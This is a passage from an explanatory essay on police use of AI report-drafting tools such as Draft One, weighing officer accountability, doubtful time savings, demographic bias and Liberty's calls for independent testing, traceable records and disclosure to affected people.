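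Supporters also argue that refusing to approve AI tools won't stop officers from using them. An approved tool with a log is easier to test than a private ChatGPT account. A writer for Police1 notes that officers are already experimenting with AI, and recommends that departments name approved tools, limit what data officers may enter and make both officer and supervisor responsible for every word. Fortune (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that prosecutors never want an officer to testify that "the AI wrote that, I didn't".

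Personal responsibility for a report gives officers a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't show them what the tool would have written about the same incident if the person involved had belonged to a different demographic group. The promised time savings are also uncertain. Besides the trial in which Draft One saved no time, Adams cites a study of another tool that added 18.5 minutes per incident. Careful review would further reduce any time the tool saved.

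Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for binding rules that would require independent testing before police use any AI system on communities, require continued monitoring, and ban systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Liberty also wants a named person to be accountable for every AI-assisted decision, a traceable record of how each decision was reached, and a regulator to enforce the rules.

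Compulsory testing is the demand that most directly addresses inherited bias, because it doesn't depend on an officer noticing the bias. But the ban would need a threshold. A large enough test will find some difference in how almost any language model treats different groups, and the same is true of the officers in almost any police station. Parliament or a regulator would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable for each task, and whether to compare the tool with perfect equality or with the officers it assists.

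Liberty's demand for a traceable record is also open to interpretation. If it means tracing a particular adjective in a draft back to the training text it came from, the rule would exclude every current language model, because nobody can do that yet. A force could, however, keep the recording, the prompt, the model's version, the first draft and the signed report, which would be enough for an outsider to rerun the case with a different name.

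Liberty also wants police to tell people when AI has assisted a decision that affects them, and to give them enough information to challenge it. Telling them matters because courts usually enforce the equality duty only when someone brings a case. Bridges could sue because he knew about the cameras in Cardiff, but a suspect whose case summary left out his claim of self-defence may never learn that a language model wrote it.
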